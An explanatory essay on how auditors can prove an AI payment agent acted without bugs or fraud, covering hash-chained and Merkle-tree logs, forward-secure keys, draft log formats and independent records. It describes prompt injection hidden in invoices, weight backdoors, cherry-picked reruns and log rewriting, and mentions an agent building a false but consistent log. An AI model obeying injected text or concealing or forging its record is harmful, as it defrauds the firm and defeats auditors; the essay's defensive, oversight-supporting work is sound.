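# Proving that a software agent acted without the influence of a bug or fraud

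## What has to be shown, and the ways an agent can be corrupted

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. Most agents now combine a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary code that turns some of that text into actions, such as paying an invoice, sending a message or refusing an insurance claim. A customer, an auditor or a court may later ask for proof that neither a bug nor fraud influenced what the agent did. A bug is an unintended defect in code, configuration, model serving or hardware. Fraud is deliberate interference by an outsider or an insider with the agent, its inputs, its instructions or its records. "Corruption" here means the influence of either.

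The demand for such proof is older than language models. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) observed in *Accountable Algorithms* that when computers pick taxpayers for audit or travellers for searches, publishing the rule is not enough, because people can still wonder whether that rule decided their own case.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Whoever deploys the agent is responsible for protecting the log against tampering. This is a sensible standard for what an investigator should be able to recover, but an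 investigator can reconstruct a payment in detail and still not know what caused it.

### One payment, followed through the parts of an agent

Suppose a firm uses an agent to read supplier invoices that arrive by email, keep the file of suppliers' bank details up to date, and pay what falls due. One morning the agent sends 48,200 euros to a supplier whose account number in the file had changed the day before. An auditor notices the timing and asks whether the agent acted properly.

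The payment starts with a clerk, who has told the agent to pay approved invoices on their due dates. The clerk's instruction goes to the harness, the code that sends requests to the model, carries out its tool calls and normally writes the log. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. Here the context consists of the clerk's instruction, the firm's standing rules, the invoice, the supplier's entry in the file and a description of each available tool. The harness then sends the context to the machines that run the model. Those machines often belong to another company.

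On those machines the model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the serving software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, repeating the process until the output is finished. Here the output contains a tool call, a request to pay 48,200 euros to a given account. The harness passes the request to the bank, receives a confirmation, adds it to the context and calls the model again. The model then writes that the invoice is paid. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes this loop of prompt, model call, action and observed result as an agent's most basic machinery.

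The model can reach the bank only through its harness, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as the system that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and where it stores its state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes logging and tracing every step among the harness's functions, so the code that might have caused a wrong payment also produces the record of it. Some writers reserve the word "harness" for the part that operates during a run, but the broad sense suits an auditor better because a fault anywhere in the surrounding layer can change the payment. Two agents that use the same model are not necessarily the same agent, since an update to the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays unchanged, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out.

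### Seven explanations

The supplier may have moved to another bank, in which case the payment is fine, but thieves make the same claim. Prince George's County, Maryland, lists requests to update a legitimate vendor's bank details among the usual forms of the scam on its *Business Email Compromise* page for victims. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put reported losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for 2025.

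A defect in the harness could have caused it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from the spring of 2026. The company, which develops the Claude models, had changed its coding agent to save cost, so that a session left idle for over an hour would lose its older reasoning once. Because of a bug, the harness discarded that reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. The model and the machines serving it were unaffected. A similar defect in the invoice agent could drop a note that the new account number still awaited confirmation.

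The fault may also have been in model serving. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs that degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong type of server; at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. If a bug like these changed a single digit of an account number, it would probably cause no loss, because European account numbers contain check digits that expose such errors. But if a fault made the model copy another supplier's valid number from the context, that number would pass the check.

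Someone may have tampered with the model. An insider with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could alter them so that the agent misdirects payments whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. Behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present is called a backdoor. Kroll and colleagues cite a backdoor in ordinary software, in Juniper's NetScreen security devices, that went undetected for years even though experts had reviewed the product.

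The invoice itself may have carried the attack. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. *A2AS* (2025) describes a nearly identical case, in which hidden text in an invoice makes a financial assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. In *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), four automated attack-testing services tried to make agents in ten open-source applications, including a banking assistant, break their security policies. Verified success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%.

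A thief may have used a stolen login. IC3 describes criminals who take over legitimate email accounts by deception or intrusion, then make unauthorized transfers. A thief with the clerk's password could tell the agent to change the number, and the agent would be obeying what looked like its proper user. The thief could also use the supplier's mailbox to send an ordinary notice of new bank details, with no hidden text.

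The last possibility is that someone edited the log afterwards. For example, an employee might have changed the supplier file by hand and then rewritten the log so that the agent appeared to have done it because of an email. The recorded reasoning would then be fabricated, and searching it for a bug or an injection would be pointless. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since a thief with a stolen login would also have reason to edit the log.

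### Why the claim is hard to prove

Showing that neither a bug nor fraud influenced the payment means proving a negative. Nobody can list everything that might have gone wrong, and each possibility needs its own evidence. Proof that the clerk's login was genuine, for example, doesn't show whether the compiler can be trusted. A clean test history is also limited evidence. The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own use of the product, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause once they were looking for it.

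It is also a claim about causes. Suppose the auditor finds a hidden instruction in the invoice. The model may have ignored it, and the account number may have changed because the supplier really moved banks. The auditor has to ask whether the agent would have made the same payment without the hidden text, but logs record only what did happen. Chance makes the comparison harder. During the 2025 compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, and users' early complaints looked like ordinary variation.

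The evidence also depends on who controls the records. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, and that the agent often records its own approvals. Whoever controls the machine can rewrite the log to show something other than what the software did. Kroll and colleagues explain that operators therefore generally restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to a separate, restricted machine. Even purpose-built systems have this limit. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a tamper-evident log for agents on personal computers, but its guarantees don't hold against anyone with full administrative control of the machine, who can stop the logger, alter the storage and rebuild the log. Zhang also distinguishes knowing what happened from proving it to a third party. The invoice firm, for example,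 may know that its agent behaved correctly and still be unable to prove it.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their content or timing. It argues that mechanical checks cannot establish that a record is true, only that it is well formed, because a false record can pass them all. An agent's own statement doesn't prove what it did either. In GreyZone, an agent's statement that it had disclosed a secret did not count as a leak; a separate program had to find that someone unauthorized had the secret. The equivalent check for the invoice agent is the bank's record of the transfer.

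### Following the software is one thing, sound software another

People who say "the system worked properly" may mean that the agent followed its software, that the software was sound, or that the decision was good. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Suppose the firm's approved rules let the agent accept new bank details from any message sent from a supplier's usual address. A thief takes over the supplier's mailbox and sends new details. The agent updates the file and pays the thief, exactly as its software specifies. Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for decisions made under announced rules that are applied consistently in every case. They are explicit that procedural regularity does not make the rules good, and here a poor rule let the thief take the money.

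A good outcome doesn't prove that a run was free of bugs or fraud either. A harness defect might skip the confirmation step on a day when the supplier would have confirmed the number anyway. The payment would then be correct even though a bug influenced the agent's process. Conversely, sound software can make a bad decision if nobody has told it that the goods arrived broken.

Anthropic's 2026 incident shows how easily the claims get mixed up. Three changes had made its coding agent worse, but only one, the loss of reasoning, was a bug. Engineers had deliberately lowered the default for how long the model reasons and added an instruction to keep answers short, and both changes worked as intended. The company later judged the lower default to be the wrong tradeoff, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation when it tested the effect of the instruction. All three changes were part of the official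 product, so an auditor who checked only whether users were running the official version would have missed them.

### Six questions

An investigator can make the large claim manageable by splitting it along the links between the clerk and the bank. For the 48,200 euro payment, this gives six questions.

1. Is the record of the run unaltered and complete? Nobody may have rewritten the entry about the account number, and no relevant entry may be missing.
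2. Was the instruction genuine? It must have come from the clerk, with authority to give it, and it must cover this payment.
3. Did the approved code and model run? A firm may have approved one version of the harness or the model while another was on the machine.
4. Was the computation correct? The right model can still produce the wrong number on a faulty chip or through a faulty compiler.
5. Did a malicious input cause the action? The invoice, an email or a tool result may have contained an injected instruction, or simply a lie.
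6. Was the approved software itself free of defects and backdoors? If the approved version contained the fault, proof that it ran only proves that the fault was there.

Most rival explanations each fall under one question, but tampering with the model can fall under either of two, depending on when it happened. Comparing the model with the copy the firm approved will expose a swap made after approval, but it won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved copy. The question about the record is especially important because much of the evidence for answering the other questions comes from the record.

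None of the six establishes that the supplier really changed banks. To check this, the firm should call the supplier on a number it had before the change.

The evidence on each question may support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. Zhao and colleagues give formal rules for this three-way verdict. "Undecided" should be a separate verdict. If the firm has lost the log for the hour in which the account number changed, the loss does not show that the agent misbehaved, and it certainly does not show that the agent was clean. The legal burden of proof then determines who bears the consequences.

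### Hashes, signatures and seeds

Three technical ideas recur in almost every method for answering these questions.

A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from a file of any length, and the same file always gives the same hash. The US standards institute NIST requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen hash, or two different inputs that yield the same one. NIST also notes that changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash. So if the auditor holds a hash of Monday's log and computes it again on Friday, a mismatch will reveal even one altered digit in the account number, though not who altered it. A match means that the file has not changed since somebody took the hash, so entries that were already false on Monday will still match. A hash stored beside the log protects very little, because a forger can replace both.

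A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. Signing software computes a hash of the document and combines it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the document. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, this protects authenticity and integrity and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed, but it does not keep the content secret. A signature also does not show that the content is true. If the harness signs its log entries, the signature shows that someone with the harness's key signed that text, but that could be a thief who copied the key.

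A random seed is the number from which a computer starts generating seemingly random choices. Programs normally generate these choices by a fixed calculation, so the same seed gives the same sequence. A language model's output depends on a random choice at each token, so an auditor who reruns the model on the same context without the seed may get a different answer even if there was no bug or fraud. The auditor can repeat the original choices by using the same seed and keeping the rest of the calculation the same.

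Randomness can also hide fraud. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. A result based on tails cannot be shown to be improper, because the coin does sometimes land tails. A corrupt operator can rerun the program until it produces the preferred result, and a computer can make thousands or millions of attempts in minutes. An insider at the invoice firm could feed the agent the same doubtful bank details until one run accepts them, then keep that run's record and delete the rest. Each token in the surviving record would still follow correctly from its seed. Ruling this out requires a seed that the operator cannot choose or predict, and a record that includes every run.

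## Logs that reveal later changes

To be able to prove when they had an idea, scientists traditionally record it in a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, and leave no page blank. Anyone who adds an entry later has to cut or squeeze it in, which tends to leave visible signs. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, pointed out that digital files lack this protection because they can be changed without leaving a mark on the medium that holds them. The invoice agent's log is such a file, so an employee could replace one account number with another and the log would show no sign of the change.

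If the firm set up the log correctly beforehand, cryptography can make this change detectable, though it cannot stop the employee from making it or from deleting the file.

### A chain of three entries

A single hash covers only the entries that existed when the auditor took it, but the harness writes new ones all day. A hash chain extends the idea to a log that grows. For each new entry, the harness computes a hash from the entry's text together with the hash of the entry before it:

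hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and h₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each hash is computed using the previous one, so it depends on the whole log up to that point.

Suppose the harness recorded the payment of 48,200 euros in three entries:

1. The agent looked up the supplier in the file and found an account number ending in 7731.
2. The agent called the payment tool with 48,200 euros and the account ending in 7731.
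3. The bank accepted the transfer.

The harness stored the hashes h₁, h₂ and h₃ next to their log entries. An employee later edits entry 2 so that the account number ends in 2096, as the supplier's old one did. To check the log, the auditor recomputes each entry's hash from its text and the stored hash before it, then compares it with the hash stored next to the entry. Whether this check reveals the edit depends on how much the employee changed.

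| What the employee changed | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | passes | fails | passes |
| The text of entry 2, and h₂ | passes | passes | fails |
| The text of entry 2, h₂ and h₃ | passes | passes | passes |

If the employee changes only the text of entry 2, entry 3 still passes, because the auditor checks it using the stored h₂, which is unchanged. If the employee also replaces h₂ with a recomputed hash, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails. Recomputing h₃ as well makes every entry pass. The calculation involves no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can recompute its hashes, which takes a computer only seconds even for a million entries.

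The employee could also delete entry 3 along with h₃. The two remaining entries would still form a valid chain, because neither refers to later entries. A chain that only its owner holds therefore reveals little besides careless editing and disk faults.

### Checkpoints and timestamps held elsewhere

Both tricks fail if somebody outside the firm already has h₃, because the rewritten chain ends in a different hash and the shortened one has only two entries. A checkpoint is a hash of the log so far, stored with a party that the log's owner does not control, preferably with the number of entries. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source agent-logging package that needs checkpoints. The agent's operator holds the hash chain and could delete a whole day from it and recompute the rest. An outside witness that periodically stores the record count and the latest hash would expose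 the deletion. A witness under the operator's control would reassure the operator but would not give its customers proof.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the firm lodges one every hour, an employee who acts at 9:50 can rewrite every entry made since the 9:00 checkpoint. An agent that moves money should probably lodge a checkpoint before each payment, which takes one short message.

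A dishonest firm could also keep two logs and show one to its bank and the other to its auditor. Each log would agree with the checkpoints its reader had received. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a system for log owners whom nobody trusts. Everyone who receives a checkpoint passes it on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, and the auditors check that all the checkpoints fit a single history. Alternatively, the owner publishes each checkpoint where everybody sees the same one. Crosby and Wallach note that if the owner knows nobody will ever audit a particular checkpoint, the owner is free to tamper with the entries it covers.

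A trusted timestamp is a checkpoint with a date. The firm sends h₃ to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. A 9:20 stamp shows that the three entries existed by then, but not that the payment took place at the time written in the entry. Haber and Stornetta say that a timestamp should in general count only as evidence against back-dating, since any amount of time may pass between creating a document and having it stamped.

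The service itself might collude with the firm. One of Haber and Stornetta's two remedies is a hash chain run by the service. Each certificate contains details of the previous client's request, so to back-date a certificate, the service would have to insert it into a sequence of certificates that other clients already hold. A suspicious challenger can ask the next client for its certificate, then the client after that. The service and the firm could then cheat only by preparing a fake chain too long for the challenger to check to the end.

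Their other remedy needs no central service. The document's hash determines, effectively at random, which k other users must all sign the time. If half of all users were dishonest and k were 40, a forger would have to try about 2⁴⁰ versions of the document, roughly a trillion, to find one whose selected signers were all accomplices.

### Merkle trees

To show that one old entry in a hash chain belongs to the log behind today's checkpoint, the firm has to send a hash for every entry written since. Crosby and Wallach calculated that for a random entry in a log of 80 million, this takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. Their prototype arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree and needed 3,100 bytes for the same task.

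To build a Merkle tree, the software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with the hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). The root serves as the checkpoint.

To prove to the bank that the third entry is in the log, the firm sends the entry's text, d and H(a, b). The bank hashes the text to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the outcome with the root it already holds. This is called an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The bank learns nothing about the other entries, which may concern other suppliers.

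A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing it. In Crosby and Wallach's worked example, an auditor holds one root from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The owner sends five hashes:

- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the hash of entry 3
- the hash of entry 4
- the combined hash of entries 5 and 6
- the hash of entry 7

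The auditor rebuilds the old root from the hashes that cover entries 1 to 3, treating the remaining places as empty, and rebuilds the new root from all five. If both results match, the first three entries are the same in both logs, even though the auditor has read none of them. An owner who later rewrote entry 2 cannot produce such a proof.

Crosby and Wallach also attached labels to the tree. In a payment log, each entry could be labelled with its amount, and each higher node with the largest amount beneath it. An auditor could then ask for all payments above 10,000 euros and check that the owner left none out, because the owner could skip a branch only by showing that its largest amount was no higher than that. The check would cover only payments that the harness logged with the right amount.

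### Keys that the logging machine destroys

Suppose the firm's agent runs on a machine that is often offline, and an intruder takes over the machine at noon. The intruder wants to change the morning's entries before the next checkpoint goes out. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a defence against this that requires little computation, and their earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps.

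The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with a shared secret key, A₀. For each new entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the latest hash, a short tag that nobody can compute without the key. It then derives the next key by hashing the current one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and destroys Aⱼ.

At noon the intruder finds only the current key. Hashing it gives the later keys, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash to get the earlier ones, so the intruder cannot make valid codes for altered morning entries. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can derive every key in turn and check the whole log.

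Schneier and Kelsey note that after a break-in, the intruder can make the machine log whatever he wants. He can also delete entries, since only physical means such as a write-once disc or a paper printout prevent deletion. So that a shortened log can be detected, the machine ends each log with a special closing entry and then destroys the last key. An intruder who cuts off the end of a closed log cannot write a valid closing entry at the new end.

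All this assumes that the machine could be trusted until noon. An owner who planned the fraud from the start could have kept a copy of A₀ and used it to regenerate every key. The method, which cryptographers call forward-secure logging, therefore protects a firm against later intruders but does little to protect customers against the firm. Schneier and Kelsey also note that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted one doesn't need the method, because it can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Many agents that call a model over the internet could send their entries this way.

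### Shared keys and signatures

The usual authentication code is an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key mixed in. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a log in which each entry's HMAC covered its sequence number, its content and the previous entry's HMAC. The logs had ten entries each. Fernandez altered them in five ways, 100 times each:

- changing a field in a middle entry
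- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an HMAC with random characters
- forging the first entry's HMAC and copying the forgery into the second entry, so that the link between them seemed intact

The check detected all 500 alterations. A perfect score was mathematically expected, since a guessed 256-bit code almost never matches, so the result mainly shows that the program had no gross mistakes.

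In all five attacks, the attacker lacked the key. Someone who has it can change entry 2, recompute the HMACs of entries 2 to 10, and pass the check, because the new HMACs are valid for the changed text. At the invoice firm, the key would probably be stored on the machine that runs the harness, where an administrator or an intruder could read it. Fernandez also did not test removing entries from the end of the log. Under the published formula, the first seven entries of a ten-entry log are themselves a valid seven-entry log.

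Checking an HMAC requires the same key as making one, so an auditor who can verify the log could also have forged it. A digital signature avoids this problem because the firm can give its public key to the bank, the auditor and the court without enabling any of them to forge entries. But the holder of the private key can still rewrite the log and sign it again, so signatures need outside checkpoints as much as HMACs do. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a proposed log format, gives the signing key to the platform that operates the log, so that an agent cannot forge its own record.

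A signature also does not show that a record is new. Fernandez submitted one validly signed approval 1,000 times. A verifier that checked only the signature, the signer and the age of the approval accepted it every time. When the verifier also tracked which approvals it had already received, it accepted only the first submission.

Signing log entries is slower than chaining them. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere. For most firms, a sensible compromise is to chain every entry and sign only the checkpoints.

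### What the log has to contain

A perfectly preserved log is of little use if it lacks what the investigator needs. To test the explanations for the 48,200 euro payment, an investigator needs these items:

- **The exact context sent to the model at each call.** A tidy transcript of the conversation is not enough. When a bug made Anthropic's coding agent discard its earlier reasoning, the fault lay in the difference between what the model should have received and what it did receive.
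- **The versions of the model, the harness and the standing prompt.** Without them nobody can tell whether the approved ones ran.
- **The sampling settings and the random seed.** A rerun needs both to repeat the original choices.
- **The arguments and result of every tool call.** The account number is one of these arguments.
- **The version of the firm's policy in force at the time.** The rule on new bank details may have changed since.
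- **The time of each event.** It lets the investigator match the log against the bank's and the mail server's records.

Two proposals from 2026 set out formats for agent logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) chains each entry to the one before and makes signatures optional. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a session's log, a hash chain, a public key and a small checking program into one file that anyone can verify offline. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. No IETF working group has adopted either draft, so a vendor that advertises conformity with one is following an individual author's proposal. An Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif's second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027, and Stone's current version expires on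 8 March 2027.

The table compares the list with the March 2026 version of Agent Audit Trail and the September 2026 version of AIVS.

| What an investigator needs | Agent Audit Trail | AIVS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | Optional hash of the input | No field |
| Model version | Optional | No field |
| Harness and prompt versions | Agent version required; configuration hash recommended at the start of a session | Optional name of the software that produced the file |
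| Sampling settings and seed | No field | No field |
| Tool arguments and results | Required, as hashes only | Required as text, but outside the hash chain |
| Policy version | Optional reference in decision entries | No field |
| Time | Required, from the agent's side | Required, self-reported |

Neither format has a field for the seed, so a firm that followed either one exactly might be unable to repeat a run. Both allow additional data, and a firm that wants its agent's decisions to be checkable should record the seed there.

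The gap in AIVS concerning tool arguments is more serious. Each entry's hash covers seven fields: the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. The hash excludes the arguments and results so that software can shorten long results and black out passwords without breaking the chain. So someone could change the account number in the payment entry from 7731 to 2096, and every hash and the signature would still verify. Yet the draft states that the chain makes a change to any field detectable. It also describes storing JavaScript source as cryptographic proof of what code ran, although the source is outside the chain too. Stone could close the gap by shortening and blacking out the text first, then including a hash of the edited text in the chain.

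A hash protects only the exact bytes that go into it, so how a log converts its fields to bytes matters. Earlier versions of AIVS joined the fields with colons before hashing them. The fields "a:b" and "c" therefore gave the same string as "a" and "b:c", and two different entries could share a hash. Stone replaced this rule in April 2026. Agent Audit Trail prescribes a published standard for writing the data in one fixed form, which also prevents false alarms when two programs order the same fields differently.

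Agent Audit Trail stores a hash of the tool arguments. Its entries must not contain raw inputs or outputs, so a firm that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system. An auditor who receives the text can hash it and confirm that it is the original. If the firm has lost the text or withholds it, the auditor cannot tell from the hash where the money went. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording the agent's conversation itself. This would give an investigator more evidence, but the firm would have more data to protect.

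Stone's draft acknowledges that an agent in control of its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start.

### A working system and its cost

Zhang's *Right to History* describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a tamper-evident log of what agents do on a personal computer. Only PunkGo may add to the log. When an agent submits an action, PunkGo checks that the agent has permission and enough budget, then writes the entry, updates a Merkle tree and returns a receipt with the entry's hash. On a desktop computer, the median time per action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second. By Zhang's estimate, a person's agents typically perform hundreds or a few thousand actions a day, so the delay is hardly noticeable.

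In one test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five entries directly in the database. The entry's new hash no longer matched the tree, so the inclusion proof failed. For a log of 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was only 448 bytes, as expected. Producing it took 19 milliseconds because the implementation first loaded every hash in the log, which a Merkle tree doesn't require. Zhang also tried to measure a log of 100,000 entries but gave up because filling it took too long.

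PunkGo also writes no log entry when it refuses an action, though a fraud investigator would want one. Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions, and the log recorded only the 15 permitted ones. If hidden text in an invoice made the agent try a forbidden transfer before it made a permitted one, the log would not show the first attempt. Zhang defends the choice by arguing that the budget limits repeated probing, and mentions that logging refusals could become an option. It should be the default for an agent that handles money.

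### Privacy and the duty to delete

An invoice agent's exact context contains names, bank details and private correspondence. Keeping all of it for years is risky, and European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases. A log designed to expose every deletion seems to conflict with that right.

The log never has to leave the firm. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, clients send the timestamping service only a hash, which is enough to fix a document's content and date without disclosing the document. A firm can do the same with its checkpoints, so the outside witness never holds any customer's data.

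However, a hash of short or predictable data can reveal that data. If the firm deals with 500 suppliers, anyone who has the supplier file and the hash of an account number can hash all 500 numbers and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to mix a long random value into the data before hashing and store that value with the data. Once the firm has deleted both, nobody can test guesses against the hash. Sharif's draft also treats hashing as incomplete protection and tells firms to identify entries that contain personal data even in hashed form.

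To delete an entry, Agent Audit Trail replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's number, time and place in the chain and records a reason for the removal. The tombstone doesn't match the hash stored in the next entry, so it also includes the original entry's hash, and checking software accepts the break. This helps honest firms, but a dishonest one could remove the entry about the account number and give data protection as the reason. The auditor would see that an entry had been removed, but would have only the firm's word for why. Requiring an outside party to sign each tombstone would help.

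Zhang suggests encrypting each person's data under a separate key and building the Merkle tree over the encrypted text. The firm can then erase the data by destroying the key, and the tree can still be verified. PunkGo doesn't do this yet. Schneier and Kelsey's chain already ran over encrypted entries, so a reader with keys to only some of the log could verify all of it. Crosby and Wallach let the owner remove old entries altogether, using labels in the tree to prove that only entries of an agreed kind had been removed.

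With any of these methods, the firm loses evidence when it erases data. After the firm has destroyed the text of the invoice, an auditor can still confirm that the log had an entry at that place, but can no longer search the invoice for hidden instructions or run the model on it again. The firm has to set the retention period before it knows which payments somebody will dispute, and the period must be at least as long as any legal minimum for keeping logs.

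## Checking an agent's log against an independent record

Suppose the invoice firm hash-chained every entry in its log and gave its bank hourly checkpoints, and the auditor finds that all the hashes match. The agent could still have made a second payment that morning that the harness never logged. To find it, the auditor needs a record kept by someone other than the firm.

### What makes a claim checkable

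An auditor should settle what a claim means before opening any log, according to Zhao and colleagues. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy the agent had to follow, and which version of it
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for getting from those records to a verdict

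The claim "Our agent is safe" doesn't specify a policy, the actions covered, a period, the records to check or what counts as a breach. "Every payment the agent made in March went to the account in the supplier file, as version 4 of our payment rules requires" specifies the first three. The firm would still have to name the records, such as the bank's statement and the file's change history, and say what counts as a breach.

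Under the decision rule, the claim is contradicted if the records establish that an action it covers broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action it covers, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecided, and the auditor names the missing record. Some breaches consist of a missing step, such as a payment made without approval. The auditor can establish that breach only if the approval log is complete for the period of the payment, because otherwise the firm may have lost the approval.

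Financial auditors already work this way. Their standards distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that every event was recorded. But financial auditors can usually ask customers and banks for their own records of a transaction, which an agent's auditor often cannot do.

### Why a valid log can leave out an action

Zhao and colleagues prove that the audited party's own log can never support such a claim by itself. Their proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent made two approved payments. In the other, it made the same two payments and a third, unapproved one that the harness didn't log. The auditor receives the same log in both cases, showing only the two approved payments.

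A fixed rule always gives the same verdict for the same records. "Supported" would be wrong if the third payment took place, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. So a rule that never gives a wrong verdict has to return "undecided" whether or not the payment took place.

The auditor can tell a history with the unlogged payment from one without it only by checking something that differs between them, such as the bank's list of transfers. Hashes and signatures are the same in both, because the harness computes them from the entries it wrote. A checkpoint that the firm filed with its bank would also be the same.

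A claim that every payment was approved is much easier to refute than to support. If the bank confirms a payment and a complete approval log contains no approval for it, the claim is false, however many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every payment, since any of them could be unapproved.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent record is accurate. The first assumption is doubtful for the invoice firm, where an employee might have changed the supplier file by hand and then written log entries attributing the change to the agent. An auditor who suspects this should find a claim contradicted only if a record kept by someone else confirms that the action took place and that the agent took it.

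### One claim and five sets of evidence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented teaching case. A firm's agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them to people outside, and the firm says that a person approves every external email. That statement doesn't specify a policy, period or record, so they rewrite it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

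The policy requires a grant for each such email. A grant is a permission that a separate system, the authorization server, issues and logs. Here the grant must include the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The new claim is narrower than the old one because it doesn't cover emails without attachments.

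The agent writes its own log, and the authorization server logs the grants. Every outgoing email has to pass through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery and hashes any attachments. The conclusions the auditor can draw depend on which of these three records are available and whether they agree.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. From this, the auditor can tell what the agent could have done in March but not what it did, so the claim is undecided.

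In State B, all three records are available for one email, tx-19. The agent's log names a grant. The server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and the hash it computed matches. This email complied with the policy, but the claim about March stays undecided until the auditor has matched every other delivery.

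**State C.** The agent sent tx-23 to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat window but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway's record confirms the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant that covers it. This contradicts the claim about March. Alvarez may have intended to send the email, but the approval the policy required doesn't exist.

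**State D.** The agent's log lists no grant for tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor cannot tell whether the email never had a grant or the record of its grant was lost, so the verdict is undecided. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

**State E.** The agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain, and it lists three emails with attachments. The gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the claim covers only what the agent sent, so the verdict on this email is undecided until another record identifies the sender, for example by showing which program connected to the gateway.

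The tx-23 email alone refutes the claim for the whole month. Even without it, tx-31 and the unexplained fourth email would leave the claim unsupported.

One firm owns all three systems in this case, so its management could order changes to all three logs, even though different teams run the systems.

### Valid hashes on false logs

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, looking for a record of the agent's run that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log written by the software itself. Language models read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that qualified, but no person re-checked this result.

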